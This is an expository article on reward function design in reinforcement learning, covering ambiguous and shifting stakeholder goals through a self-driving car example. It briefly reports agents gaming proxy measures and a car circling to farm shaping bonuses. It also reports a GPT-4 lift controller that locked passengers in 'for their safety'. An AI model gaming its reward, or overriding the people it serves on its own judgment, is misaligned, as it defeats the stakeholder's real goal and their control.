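# Why ambiguous and shifting requirements make reward functions hard to design

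## What is a reward function, and why does it need an exact goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to get the highest numerical score it can. The score comes from a reward function, a formula that gives a number to each step the agent takes. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) reviews the method's successes, which include programs that beat the best human Go players and controllers that fly stratospheric balloons. Research papers mostly take the reward function as given, but in a real project somebody has to write it, usually starting from another person's request in ordinary words.

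The request may be ambiguous, meaning it fits several reward functions that would produce different behaviour. It may also shift over time, because the goal changes or the person who holds it states it differently. Either problem can occur without the other, but both affect the agent through the reward function, so it helps to know first how that function works.

### A drive to work

Take a self-driving car that carries a passenger to her office every morning. She is the stakeholder, the person whose goal the agent should serve. The designer is the person or program that writes the reward function, and is sometimes also the stakeholder.

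At any moment the car is in some state, which includes its position and speed, the lights ahead and the traffic around it. It chooses an action, such as braking or steering left. A new state follows, which depends on the old state, the action and chance, such as whether a cyclist pulls out. The car's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. The sequence of states and actions over one whole drive is a trajectory, written τ.

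For every step the reward function takes in the state, the action and the state that follows, and gives back a number r. The return of a drive is the sum of these numbers, with later ones usually counted for less:

G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the designer subtracts 1 point for each minute the car is on the road and gives it 60 points on arrival. With γ = 1, which means no discounting, a 25-minute drive earns 35 points and a 30-minute drive earns 30. If the car instead makes one decision per second and γ is 0.99, then at the start of a half-hour drive the arrival bonus is worth less than a ten-millionth of its 60 points, and the car has almost no incentive to reach the office. The discount factor is therefore part of the goal the designer specifies, even though, as Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error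 Reward Design*, designers typically choose it to give the learning algorithm a workable horizon.

Because of chance, one policy can produce many different drives. The goal of training is therefore to find the policy with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[G(τ)], which is the average return over the drives that the policy would produce.

Roy compares the reward to the score in a game, as opposed to a road map. The designer has to be able to rate solutions but does not need to know how to solve the task, so a trained program can end up better at it than anyone who worked on the program. However, the rating has to be written as a formula, and the formula has to give sensible numbers in every situation the agent may reach, including those nobody pictured when writing it.

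### Goal, measure and reward

People often use the word "objective" for the goal, the measure of success and the training reward, which should be kept separate. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) distinguishes them using the example of a robot arm. The goal is for the arm to pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The measure of success is the share of attempts that succeed, so eight successes in ten give a score of 0.8. The training reward is a sum of terms for reaching towards the cube, lifting it and holding it.

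With the car, the goal is in the passenger's head, and she may never have put it fully into words. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a way of getting from there to something a computer can measure. The designer lists everything the stakeholder asks for, asks why each item matters until the answers stop leading anywhere deeper, and then looks for a measurable stand-in. Their driving example runs roughly as follows:

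| What the passenger asks for | What lies behind it | Measurable stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| avoid traffic and construction | a short trip | trip duration in seconds |
| avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | a cheap trip | trip cost in dollars |
| drive safely | few collisions | peak acceleration or jerk |
| drive smoothly | little discomfort | a passenger satisfaction score |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. A quantity like this becomes a reward feature once it has a weight in the reward function. Something can get lost at each step to the right in the table. The safety row shows this most clearly, because peak acceleration is high in an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian and very low when a car rolls gently into a bicycle. Shi and Knox warn that an agent may be able to game such stand-ins, and advise using several at once so that gaming all of them would require behaviour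 close to the real goal.

The measure of success can also fail to match the goal. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) observe that a cautious safety driver who intervenes early lowers this figure but raises the number of miles per collision. Both figures cover only distance and a count of bad events. Knox and colleagues' criteria for judging a drive also include travel time, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and the effects on everyone outside the car.

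The reward function that the designer writes is called the proxy reward, to distinguish it from what the stakeholder wants.

### The reward design problem

If the designer has a measure of success, the obvious move is to use that measure as the reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that this can be a poor choice. They separated the reward, which the agent learns to maximise, from what they called fitness, the standard by which somebody outside judges the agent. The task is then to find the reward function whose trained agent has the highest expected fitness:

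best R = arg max E[F(A(R))]

A(R) is the agent produced by training on the reward function R, and F is the designer's own measure of how well the agent does. The designer judges the agent only by F, not by how much reward it earned.

In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues put an agent on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating keeps the agent from being hungry for one step. After drinking, the agent has a 0.1 probability of becoming thirsty again at each step, and it cannot eat while thirsty. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking does not directly increase it. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn under each function for a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

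Many of these rewards beat every reward built on fitness alone. The best one gave −0.05 for a step spent hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for a step spent hungry with thirst quenched, so it favored quenching thirst, which the fitness function does not count. When a reward made quenched thirst too attractive, agents drank far more than they needed and ate too seldom. The simplest fitness-based reward, which was positive when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect that the lack of negative rewards was to blame. If an agent's estimates start near zero and each hungry step brings a small negative reward, the agent soon rates the actions it has tried below those it has not, so it keeps exploring.

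The experiment was tiny and its search was exhaustive, which would be infeasible for a car project. More importantly here, F was known exactly, whereas a passenger's request rarely specifies it exactly. If the request is ambiguous, more than one F fits her words, and each may have a different best reward function. If her goal changes, the designer has solved the problem for an F that no longer applies. A better search over reward functions fixes neither problem, because the search relies on the F it is given.

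### Sparse, dense and shaped rewards

A reward that matches the measure of success is often sparse. For example, a car might get 1 for reaching the office and 0 for everything else. An untrained car that picks its actions more or less at random will almost never reach the office, so nearly all its attempts score 0 and it can't learn which were better. Designers therefore tend to replace sparse rewards with dense ones, which give informative numbers at many steps, and they mostly find these by trial and error.

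One way to make a reward denser is shaping, which adds extra terms that hint at good behaviour. In the driving literature, these terms encourage the car to stay near the centre of the lane, keep away from other vehicles and avoid changing lanes. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and confidently identified shaping in 13 of them. They recommend instead that designers "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." A penalty for changing lanes, for example, will also discourage the car from moving away from a driver who is swerving. In one of the reviewed projects, the developers reported that their cars missed the best racing line, partly because the reward encouraged them to stay in the middle of the track.

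There is a safe form of shaping. As Booth and colleagues note, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add hints without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state a potential Φ, a rough estimate of how promising it is, and adds to each step the bonus

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

If the potential Φ is minus the number of kilometres left to the office, and there is no discounting, the car gains a point for each kilometre it gets closer and loses one for each kilometre it moves away, so a lap around the block earns no net bonus. A bonus that rewards progress but doesn't penalise moving away would add points on every lap, and the car could do best by circling forever. Over a whole trip, the bonuses based on Φ add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a trip can end,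 all policies get the same total bonus from a given starting point, so the bonus doesn't change their ranking.

That guarantee preserves the designer's original reward, including any faults. If that reward left out comfort, the car will more quickly learn an uncomfortable driving style.

### What an omission means in a formula

Suppose the passenger gets into an ordinary taxi and says, "To the office, quickly, please." The driver knows that she doesn't want him to run red lights or throw her against the door. She mentioned neither, but he has spent years among people who want roughly what she wants. If he is unsure whether she would pay for the toll bridge, he asks. If she remembers halfway there that she has a train to catch, he takes her to the station instead.

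A standard training algorithm has the reward function to go on and no one to ask. Many reward functions are weighted sums of features, and for such a function the return of a trip (without discounting) is

G = w₁ × duration + w₂ × cost + w₃ × jerk

with negative weights for things the passenger dislikes. Leaving jerk out of the formula is arithmetically the same as setting w₃ to zero. A smooth trip and a sickening one of equal length and cost then have equal returns, and if the sickening one is a second shorter, it wins. Knox and colleagues quote an earlier phrase for this: an omission "implicitly expresses indifference". Their example is a reward for progress towards the destination that ignores the passenger's experience, under which the car may learn to accelerate and brake hard. No weight stands for "use your judgement".

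Naming every feature is still not enough, because the weights carry decisions of their own. Say a designer gives 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. That looks like a stern penalty. But the car breaks even between driving and staying parked when

p × 10 + (1 − p) × (−50) = 0

where p is the chance of arriving safely. The solution is p = 5/6, so by this formula a car that crashes on one trip in seven should still set out. To rule out anything worse than one crash in a million trips, the penalty would have to be about ten million points. Knox and colleagues use this kind of calculation to check published reward functions, and it is a good test of whether a designer has stated a goal or merely a mood.

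No weight has a single correct value. Doubling every reward doesn't change which driving scores best, and in an easy task a wide range of weights may lead to the same driving. But the formula has to be exact about the trade-offs the car will face, and the designer seldom knows in advance what those will be.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

People who cannot say how many points a smooth ride is worth can often say which of two rides they would rather have had. This suggests leaving the numbers to a computer. In a preference query, a person sees two trajectories, A and B, and picks the better one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, set out the standard model of such choices, named after Bradley and Terry:

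P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(A) − G(B)))

If a candidate reward function gives both trips the same return, the model predicts an even split. If A leads by 2 points, it predicts that the person picks A about 88 per cent of the time. Fitting the reward means finding the weights w under which the recorded answers are as probable as possible, or equivalently those that minimise

L(w) = −Σ log P(chosen trip preferred to rejected trip)

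The designer usually trains a policy on the fitted reward, lets it act, shows people the new trajectories, refits the reward, and repeats. This is expensive or dangerous with real cars, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare imagined trips, each just a list of feature totals.

The method spares people the arithmetic, but someone still has to decide the goal. In one version of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' system, a language model answers the queries using a written specification of the objectives, which a person has to supply first. When a person answers the queries instead, her answers together specify the objectives. Suppose the passenger must choose between a 25-minute trip with hard braking and a 30-minute trip without it. If she has never decided what five minutes are worth to her, she must decide now or answer haphazardly. If she picks each trip half the time, the reward function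 that best fits her answers gives both trips equal returns. The formula then treats her indecision as indifference, just as it treats her as indifferent to anything it omits.

The passenger's answers only provide information about the differences she is asked to compare. If no feature measures jerk, no number of comparisons will give it a weight, and if the two trips in every pair cost the same, her answers can't determine the weight on cost. Her preferences can also change. Suppose she takes up reading on the way to work and begins to care much more about smoothness. Her old answers were clear and sincere, but unless somebody removes or discounts them, fitting will still use them as evidence of what she wants today.

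## In what ways can a request be ambiguous?

Suppose the passenger tells the designer, "Get me to work quickly but safely." She means it, and her goal won't change during the project, but the designer still can't write a reward function from those words alone. The request has several gaps, and filling one may not fill the others.

### Where the gaps are

"Safely" is vague. It could mean few collisions, no broken traffic laws, no injuries to anyone inside or outside the car, or a ride on which she never feels frightened. Each reading calls for a different reward feature. Written rules for language models have the same weakness. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that a model applying the rule "minimize harm" may count only physical harm or also include emotional and reputational harm, and may switch between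 the two unpredictably.

Even if she defined both words exactly, she still wouldn't have said how much time she would trade for how much safety. A single objective can also involve an unstated trade-off. As Knox and colleagues note, traffic offences can lead to fines, hours lost to police and courts, or time in prison, and there is no obvious rate for converting one into another.

She also cares about things she didn't mention, such as the fuel bill. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a robot sent to get coffee. The robot has at least two tasks, getting the coffee and not harming anyone in the break room, though people think of them as one.

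How the agent does a task can matter as well. A passenger may be frightened when a driver brakes later than she would like, because for a moment she can't be sure that the driver has seen the queue ahead and will stop in good time. The driver does stop in time, the trip takes no longer than it would have with earlier braking, and nobody is hurt. A designer who follows the usual advice to reward outcomes and leave the method to the agent will miss this problem unless they count the passenger's fear as an outcome and find a way to measure it.

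A request can also leave out situations nobody considered, such as how much half a trip is worth if a closed road stops the car. A natural way to reward progress is in proportion to the share of the route covered. Knox and colleagues show that this gives the same expected score to a car that always stops halfway and to one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. They would choose the second car for their own commutes. The value of a partial trip also depends on its purpose, since a passenger going to a drug store may need urgent medicine or may just want a snack.

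Finally, stakeholders can disagree even when each knows exactly what they want. The passenger may like a short cut through a residential street that residents want kept quiet. More precise wording doesn't resolve this conflict and may only make it easier to see. He et al. describe an exercise in which about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on principles for a language model. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that developers should not train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

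### Three trips and one weight

The unstated trade-off is the easiest gap to put into numbers. Say the designer settles on minutes as the measure of "quickly" and hard brakings as the measure of "safely", and that the car can make three trips. The reward function is

return = −(minutes) − w × (hard brakings)

where w is the number of minutes the passenger would spend to avoid one hard braking.

| Trip | Minutes | Hard brakings | Return if w = 1 | Return if w = 5 | Return if w = 20 |
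|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | **−24** | −40 | −100 |
| B | 25 | 1 | −26 | **−30** | −45 |
| C | 40 | 0 | −40 | −40 | **−40** |

Trip A beats trip B when 20 + 4w is less than 25 + w, or when w is below 5/3. Trip B beats trip C when 25 + w is less than 40, or when w is below 15. So A is best for a passenger who would give up less than 100 seconds to avoid a hard braking, C is best for one who would give up more than 15 minutes, and B is best for everyone in between. The designer can infer from her request only that w is greater than zero, which is consistent with all three trips.

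The weighted sum is itself a guess about what she meant. She might have meant a limit, such as "no more than one hard braking, and otherwise as fast as you can", which selects B. She might have meant that no time saving justifies a hard braking, which selects C. Knox and colleagues warn that a sum may be the wrong form, for example if a trip succeeds only when the car reaches the destination without a collision.

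Designers have to choose a number for w, and published reward functions suggest that they often choose poorly. Knox and colleagues could estimate the relevant returns for nine published reward functions for driving. Seven of them gave a higher return to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. All nine would give a higher return to driving than to staying parked even for a car that crashed more often than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, though one of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. Even under the most cautious of the nine, driving would still score higher for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for the drunk teenager. Probably no one on these projects wanted such driving, but many of the designers had adjusted the weights until training gave satisfactory results, which doesn't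 require anyone to check what crash rate the weights imply.

### Differences that do no harm

Two designers can write different reward functions for the same request, and the functions may select the same option until a new one becomes available. With the three trips above, w = 2 and w = 10 both select B. If a new road opens and offers a 30-minute trip with no hard braking, w = 2 still selects B, but w = 10 selects the new trip.

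Some differences between reward functions are harmless whatever roads exist. Doubling every reward, as noted earlier, leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does multiplying by any other positive constant. The designer can therefore measure time in minutes or seconds, as long as the whole formula is scaled to match. With w = 2 and time in minutes, trip A loses 28 points and trip B loses 27, so the car takes trip B. If the designer switches to seconds but forgets to multiply the braking weight by 60, A loses 1,208 points and B loses 1,502, so the car takes trip A, which has four hard brakings.

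The potential-based bonuses described earlier are also harmless, because they add the same total to every completed trip. If the office is 12 kilometres away, the bonus for getting closer totals 12 points. At w = 2, the returns of A, B and C go from −28, −27 and −40 to −16, −15 and −28. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the discounted total as γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving a total that depends only on the starting state.

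*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) also proves a converse, that any other kind of change to the reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer can rely on further facts about the environment. Even adding a constant can lead to a worse policy when trips differ in length. If the designer adds 2 points for every minute on the road, perhaps to make the numbers positive, each minute now adds a point instead of subtracting one. Trip C then gets 40 points, B gets 25 − w and A gets 20 − 4w, so the slowest trip wins for every positive w.

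### Clear requests that a standard reward cannot express

A request can also be unambiguous and still be impossible to write as a standard reward function. Such a function, called a Markov reward, scores each step without regard to anything earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagined a designer who knows exactly which policies she would accept, or exactly how she ranks policies or trajectories. For each of these ways of defining a task, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

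For example, suppose the passenger has a voucher for one free crossing of a toll bridge today. She wants the car to take the bridge on one of its two trips and the tunnel on the other, but she doesn't mind which trip uses the bridge. Suppose the designer gives *a* points for the bridge and *b* for the tunnel in the morning, and *c* for the bridge and *d* for the tunnel in the evening. The two acceptable days score *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, and the two unacceptable days score *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Both pairs add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the two acceptable days can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. Discounting the evening's points doesn't help, because it shrinks *c* and *d* by the same factor.

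Abel and colleagues also tested randomly generated tasks in small artificial environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no matching Markov reward, so the failures aren't confined to a few contrived puzzles. But random sets of policies don't look much like the jobs people give to machines, so the results are little guide to how often real projects have this problem. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward function expresses it in all of them. A designer who isn't sure where the agent will operate may therefore have no suitable reward function, even if she is quite sure what she wants it to do.

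The usual fix is to add memory. If the car's state in the evening includes whether it crossed the bridge in the morning, the designer can reward the right choice in each case. A reward machine does this systematically. It tracks which relevant events have happened and, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains, keeps enough memory to turn a reward that depends on history back into an ordinary one. The designer still has to know which events are relevant. Recording the entire history would avoid this, but the number of possible histories grows so fast that Abel and colleagues doubt whether rewards over them are a reasonable target for learning.

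Michael Bowling and colleagues later showed exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent when goals concern the agent's whole stream of experience, as described in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026). The preferences must satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility and a fifth axiom about time. In its simplest form, this axiom requires that delaying two futures by one step shrinks the difference in value between them by a fixed factor γ.

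The classical axiom of continuity requires that a passenger who asks the car to drive "quickly but safely" accept some chance of a crash, perhaps extremely small, in return for a quicker trip. If she would refuse any added risk, no single-number reward represents her preferences. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that she then needs a reward made of two numbers. The agent compares safety first and uses the second number only to break ties. A very large crash penalty doesn't have the same effect, because with 10 million points off for a crash and 1 point off per minute, the car will still accept an added crash risk of less than one in 10 million to save a minute.

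Few people who say "safety first" mean it this strictly, since a car that followed the rule strictly would drive an extra hour to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Public agencies also weigh safety against cost. Knox and colleagues cite the US Department of Transportation, which in 2020 put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million when assessing small reductions in the risk of death. In most cases, the designer should read the phrase as a request for a large weight on safety and find out how large.

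### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers found most of these gaps in contracts long before computer scientists encountered them. When one person hires another, they would ideally sign a complete contingent contract, which sets the pay for every action in every possible state of the world. Such a contract closely resembles a reward function in form, but nobody manages to write one. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

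Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards are incomplete for largely the same reasons as contracts. The people who write them can't think of everything, and working out and drafting further terms takes effort. Some things that matter can't be put into enforceable terms, just as some rewards can't be implemented with known techniques. The writers may also leave a term open on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for a gap between the written reward and the real goal.

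Some of the economics of incentive pay applies directly to reward functions. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers will neglect what the test doesn't measure, and a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, if the designer of a self-driving car can measure its speed well but its courtesy to other drivers only badly, she may do better to weaken the reward for speed.

But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put most weight on what makes incomplete contracts workable between people. In their example, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. After training, someone puts a vase of water in its path. The reward function doesn't cover vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract pays per box and also omits vases will walk around it. She knows that her contract has implied terms that courts would enforce, and that by custom she could face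 blame, a bad reputation or dismissal for violating them. She may also feel ashamed of breaking things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need a similar outside source of norms.

They consider writing the norms into the machine as hopeless as writing a complete contract. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will hinder their recovery. The robot would need the worker's ability to predict what the people around her would condemn.

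The comparison explains well why the gaps exist, but it is less useful for explaining how they get filled, because an omission has different effects in a contract and a reward function. A contract that doesn't mention vases leaves the matter open, and a worker or a judge can ask what the parties would have wanted. The same omission in the robot's reward function makes breaking a vase neither good nor bad, and no one interprets the formula during training.

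Sanctions also carry over badly to robots, which have no savings to lose. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that the law of agency handles incomplete instructions through rules about reasonably implied authority and penalties for misbehaviour, and that software agents differ from human ones in this respect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that external penalties are hard to transfer and suggest an internal substitute, in which the agent assigns a loss to any action it predicts people would judge wrongful. The agent must then predict these judgements well, so the difficulty moves from the reward function to the prediction.

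A robot starts with no goal except the one its designer supplies, whereas an employer must pay a worker to set aside her own interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the robot's apparent advantage disappears once the written reward differs from the real goal, because training then pushes the robot towards results its designer doesn't want.

Language models help somewhat, because they can take written instructions and supply terms that the writer left out, but they don't always supply the right ones. He et al. had GPT-4 act as a lift controller under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. When a couple asked for the lobby amid rumours of a lockdown during a deadly epidemic, the model locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later released them on the grounds that holding them longer risked more harm than good. A human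 lift operator who did this would have to answer to a court, and later operators could learn from the ruling. He et al. find no comparable safeguard in how developers train models on written principles.

### Would a longer specification do?

A more thorough specification can close some of these gaps. If the passenger adds "I'd spend five minutes to avoid one hard braking", the choice among the three trips is settled. He et al. offer some evidence that clearer specifications help. They revised ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement about what the rules required, then tested the results on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations with chatbots. The revised rules led to significantly more consistent judgements across a panel of interpreters. But the designer needs more than consistency, since every interpreter could agree on a reading that the writer never intended.

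Longer specifications also create more chances for conflict, since ten principles form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined specifications, the long documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. The study generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values and collected answers from twelve leading models. It found principles that contradict each other and passages open to several readings. In scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, answers violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often. The paper recommends using such disagreements to find the passages that need work, so its results support repeatedly revising a specification more than abandoning it. However, these documents still had gaps despite being long and written by well-funded teams.

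Adding terms to a contract can make it worse. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart argue in *More Is Less* that a clause covering one contingency leaves less to dispute if that contingency occurs, but also gives the parties a reference point that can hinder negotiation in other circumstances. This argument may well apply to the people who have to agree on a robot's reward function, such as a car maker and a regulator who have settled on one crash penalty and now need another. It doesn't apply to the robot itself, which doesn't negotiate its reward function.

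A longer specification can define a vague word or set an objective's weight, but it can't cover an objective or situation that nobody thought of. Length also doesn't settle whose wishes should count when stakeholders disagree. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) treats this last gap as an opportunity, because the people affected by a partly open goal get a chance to help complete it. This position paper argues for wider participation but deliberately leaves out the technical details, so it doesn't show how to turn the result of that participation into a reward.

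*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that the law assumes rules are incomplete and sets up institutions to apply them to particular cases. Parties to a contract sometimes leave open terms that they could have settled, because they expect to learn something that would change the answer. The passenger has a similar reason to hesitate over w. She has never ridden in the car, and after her first week of commuting she might want a different number from the one she would choose today.

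## Why do goals shift once a project is under way?

Suppose the passenger says before her first ride that she would accept a trip five minutes longer to avoid one hard braking, and after a week of commuting she says twenty. Of the three trips compared earlier, the 25-minute trip B is best by her first answer and the 40-minute trip C by her second. The designer sees only that w has risen from 5 to 20, which could have several causes.

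She may have discovered what she wanted all along, and her first answer of five was a poor guess because she had never sat in a car that brakes by itself. Or five may have been right when she said it, but her goal has changed and she now values a calm morning over an early start, perhaps because the car itself got her used to gentle driving. Her circumstances may have changed instead, for instance if she now takes her baby along. Or nothing may have changed, and she answered carelessly one of the two times.

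| What happened | Was the old answer right? | What the designer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | No | Discard it, and let her ride more before asking again |
| Changed goal | Yes, at the time | Fit the reward to newer answers, and expect further changes |
| Changed circumstances | Yes, and it still is on days without the baby | Keep both answers, and add the baby to the state |
| Noise | Nobody can tell from two answers | Ask again several times and average |

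If the designer mistakes a real change for noise and averages the two answers, w becomes 12.5 and the car keeps choosing trip B, which she no longer wants. If he mistakes noise for a real change, the car's driving style will change with her mood. If the baby is the reason her answers differ, any single value of w will be wrong on some days.

Whether a change counts as a new goal or as new circumstances depends partly on how the reward function is written. If the function has a term for a baby on board, the baby can count as one more fact about the trip. Without that term, the designer can only account for the baby by changing the weight on an existing term.

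### People who are still learning what they like

Discovery is the easiest of these to model, because the goal stays fixed and only the person's knowledge of it changes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models discovery with a standard problem in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines, called arms, with unknown average payouts. The gambler has to divide a limited number of pulls between trying arms out and using the best one found so far.

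In Chan and colleagues' version, a person and a robot play together. In each round, the person requests an arm, the robot pulls that arm or another, and the person sees the payout. The robot sees only the requests. They are scored jointly on regret, the total payout lost compared with always pulling the best arm. Similarly, a car can observe which route its passenger requests but not how much she enjoyed yesterday's route.

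If a commuter already knows the best route and asks for it more often than any other, her car can take the route she has requested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however many trips she makes.

The same rule can fail permanently if she is still learning what each route is worth to her. Suppose the tunnel is always worth 5 points. The bridge is worth 6 on average, but on her first crossing an accident delays her and it is worth only 2. She requests whichever route has the better average so far, so from the second day she asks for the tunnel. By the third day the tunnel has more requests and the car takes it every time, so she never crosses the bridge again or corrects her estimate of it. After a hundred days the car has 99 requests for the tunnel, all because of that one delay.

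The car can avoid this by occasionally taking a route she didn't ask for, less and less often over time. As long as she requests the route with the best average more often than any other, the average loss per trip shrinks towards zero.

Chan and colleagues also simulated games of 50 rounds with four arms that paid either 0 or 1. One simulated person requested the same arm after a win and a random other arm after a loss. A person playing alone by this crude rule never settles on the best arm. But a robot that knows the rule can infer from each request what the last pull paid, and use that to play well. With such a robot, the regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy played without help. Someone who chooses badly can therefore be easier to help than someone who chooses well, if the bad choices reveal more information.

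The robot has to know that the person is learning. When Chan and colleagues trained it to assume that the person already knew the best arm, the results were worse than with no robot for four of the five learning strategies they tried. Assuming the wrong kind of learning could also do harm. The people in these experiments were simulated and could see a payout after each pull, whereas a real passenger may not know how much she liked a ride.

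### Standards that form during the work

Software engineers have long dealt with clients who change their minds. Burnay and Jureta (2017), in *What If People Learn Requirements Over Time?*, cite a 1979 report that requirements at one IBM organisation changed by 25 per cent on average during development. They argue that clients learn their requirements from experience, rather than having them ready for an engineer to collect. In their example, a bank customer puts off buying a present because she doesn't know her balance, and misses a good offer. She wants an app that shows her balance anywhere only after this happens.

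Burnay and Jureta argue that stating more requirements doesn't by itself make them better, and that the client has to check them against use. A customer who asks for payments without a second login step may realise, when she tries a prototype, that she wants this only for people on her contact list. The bank, the law and the competition also keep changing, and writing requirements down takes time, so engineers who freeze the list are building a future system from old information. The paper is a theoretical sketch without new data, but it covers both clients discovering what they want and circumstances changing, which a designer could easily lump together as "the client changed her mind".

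In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched people revise their standards as they judged a language model's outputs. They recruited nine practitioners who had built products on language models and gave them up to 40 minutes with a tool for writing automatic checks. In the standard task, a model picked out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. The practitioners marked outputs good or bad and thought aloud while the tool searched for checks that agreed with their marks.

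The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered what their criteria were by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them started by rejecting any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. Another had ruled out hashtags, then had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

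The hashtag case looks like discovery, since the rule had a gap that nobody noticed until an output exposed it. The proper-noun case is harder to classify. The two participants may have realised that they never minded an occasional common noun, or they may have lowered their standard to suit what the model could do. If they lowered it, they would return to the old standard with a better model. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, because they depend on the outputs people happen to see, but a single short session with nine people can't show whether criteria settle.

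### Answers that depend on the question

Psychologists have found that people often form a preference when asked for it, rather than recall one they already had. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed studies in which two ways of asking that should be equivalent produced systematically different answers, and even opposite rankings of the same options. The passenger might choose the smoother of two trips in a preference query, but name a value for w that makes the faster trip score higher. The designer would then have two conflicting reward functions from the same person on the same day.

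Consistent answers are not reliable evidence of a real underlying goal. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) showed in six experiments that arbitrary numbers, sometimes taken from a participant's own social security number, strongly influenced what people said a familiar product or a simple experience was worth to them. Their later valuations were consistent with the first, with better or larger items valued more highly, so the answers seemed to come from stable preferences. If the designer asks the passenger, "Would you give up ten minutes to avoid a hard braking?", the ten may anchor w, and all her later answers may agree with that value. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same researchers, reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

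### How often do answers change?

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked the same people the same moral questions. Each question described two hypothetical patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as their number of dependent children, their years on the waiting list and how much they drank. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, and 132 completed all five. The sessions spanned up to two weeks.

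When people saw the same comparison repeatedly, they went against their own usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

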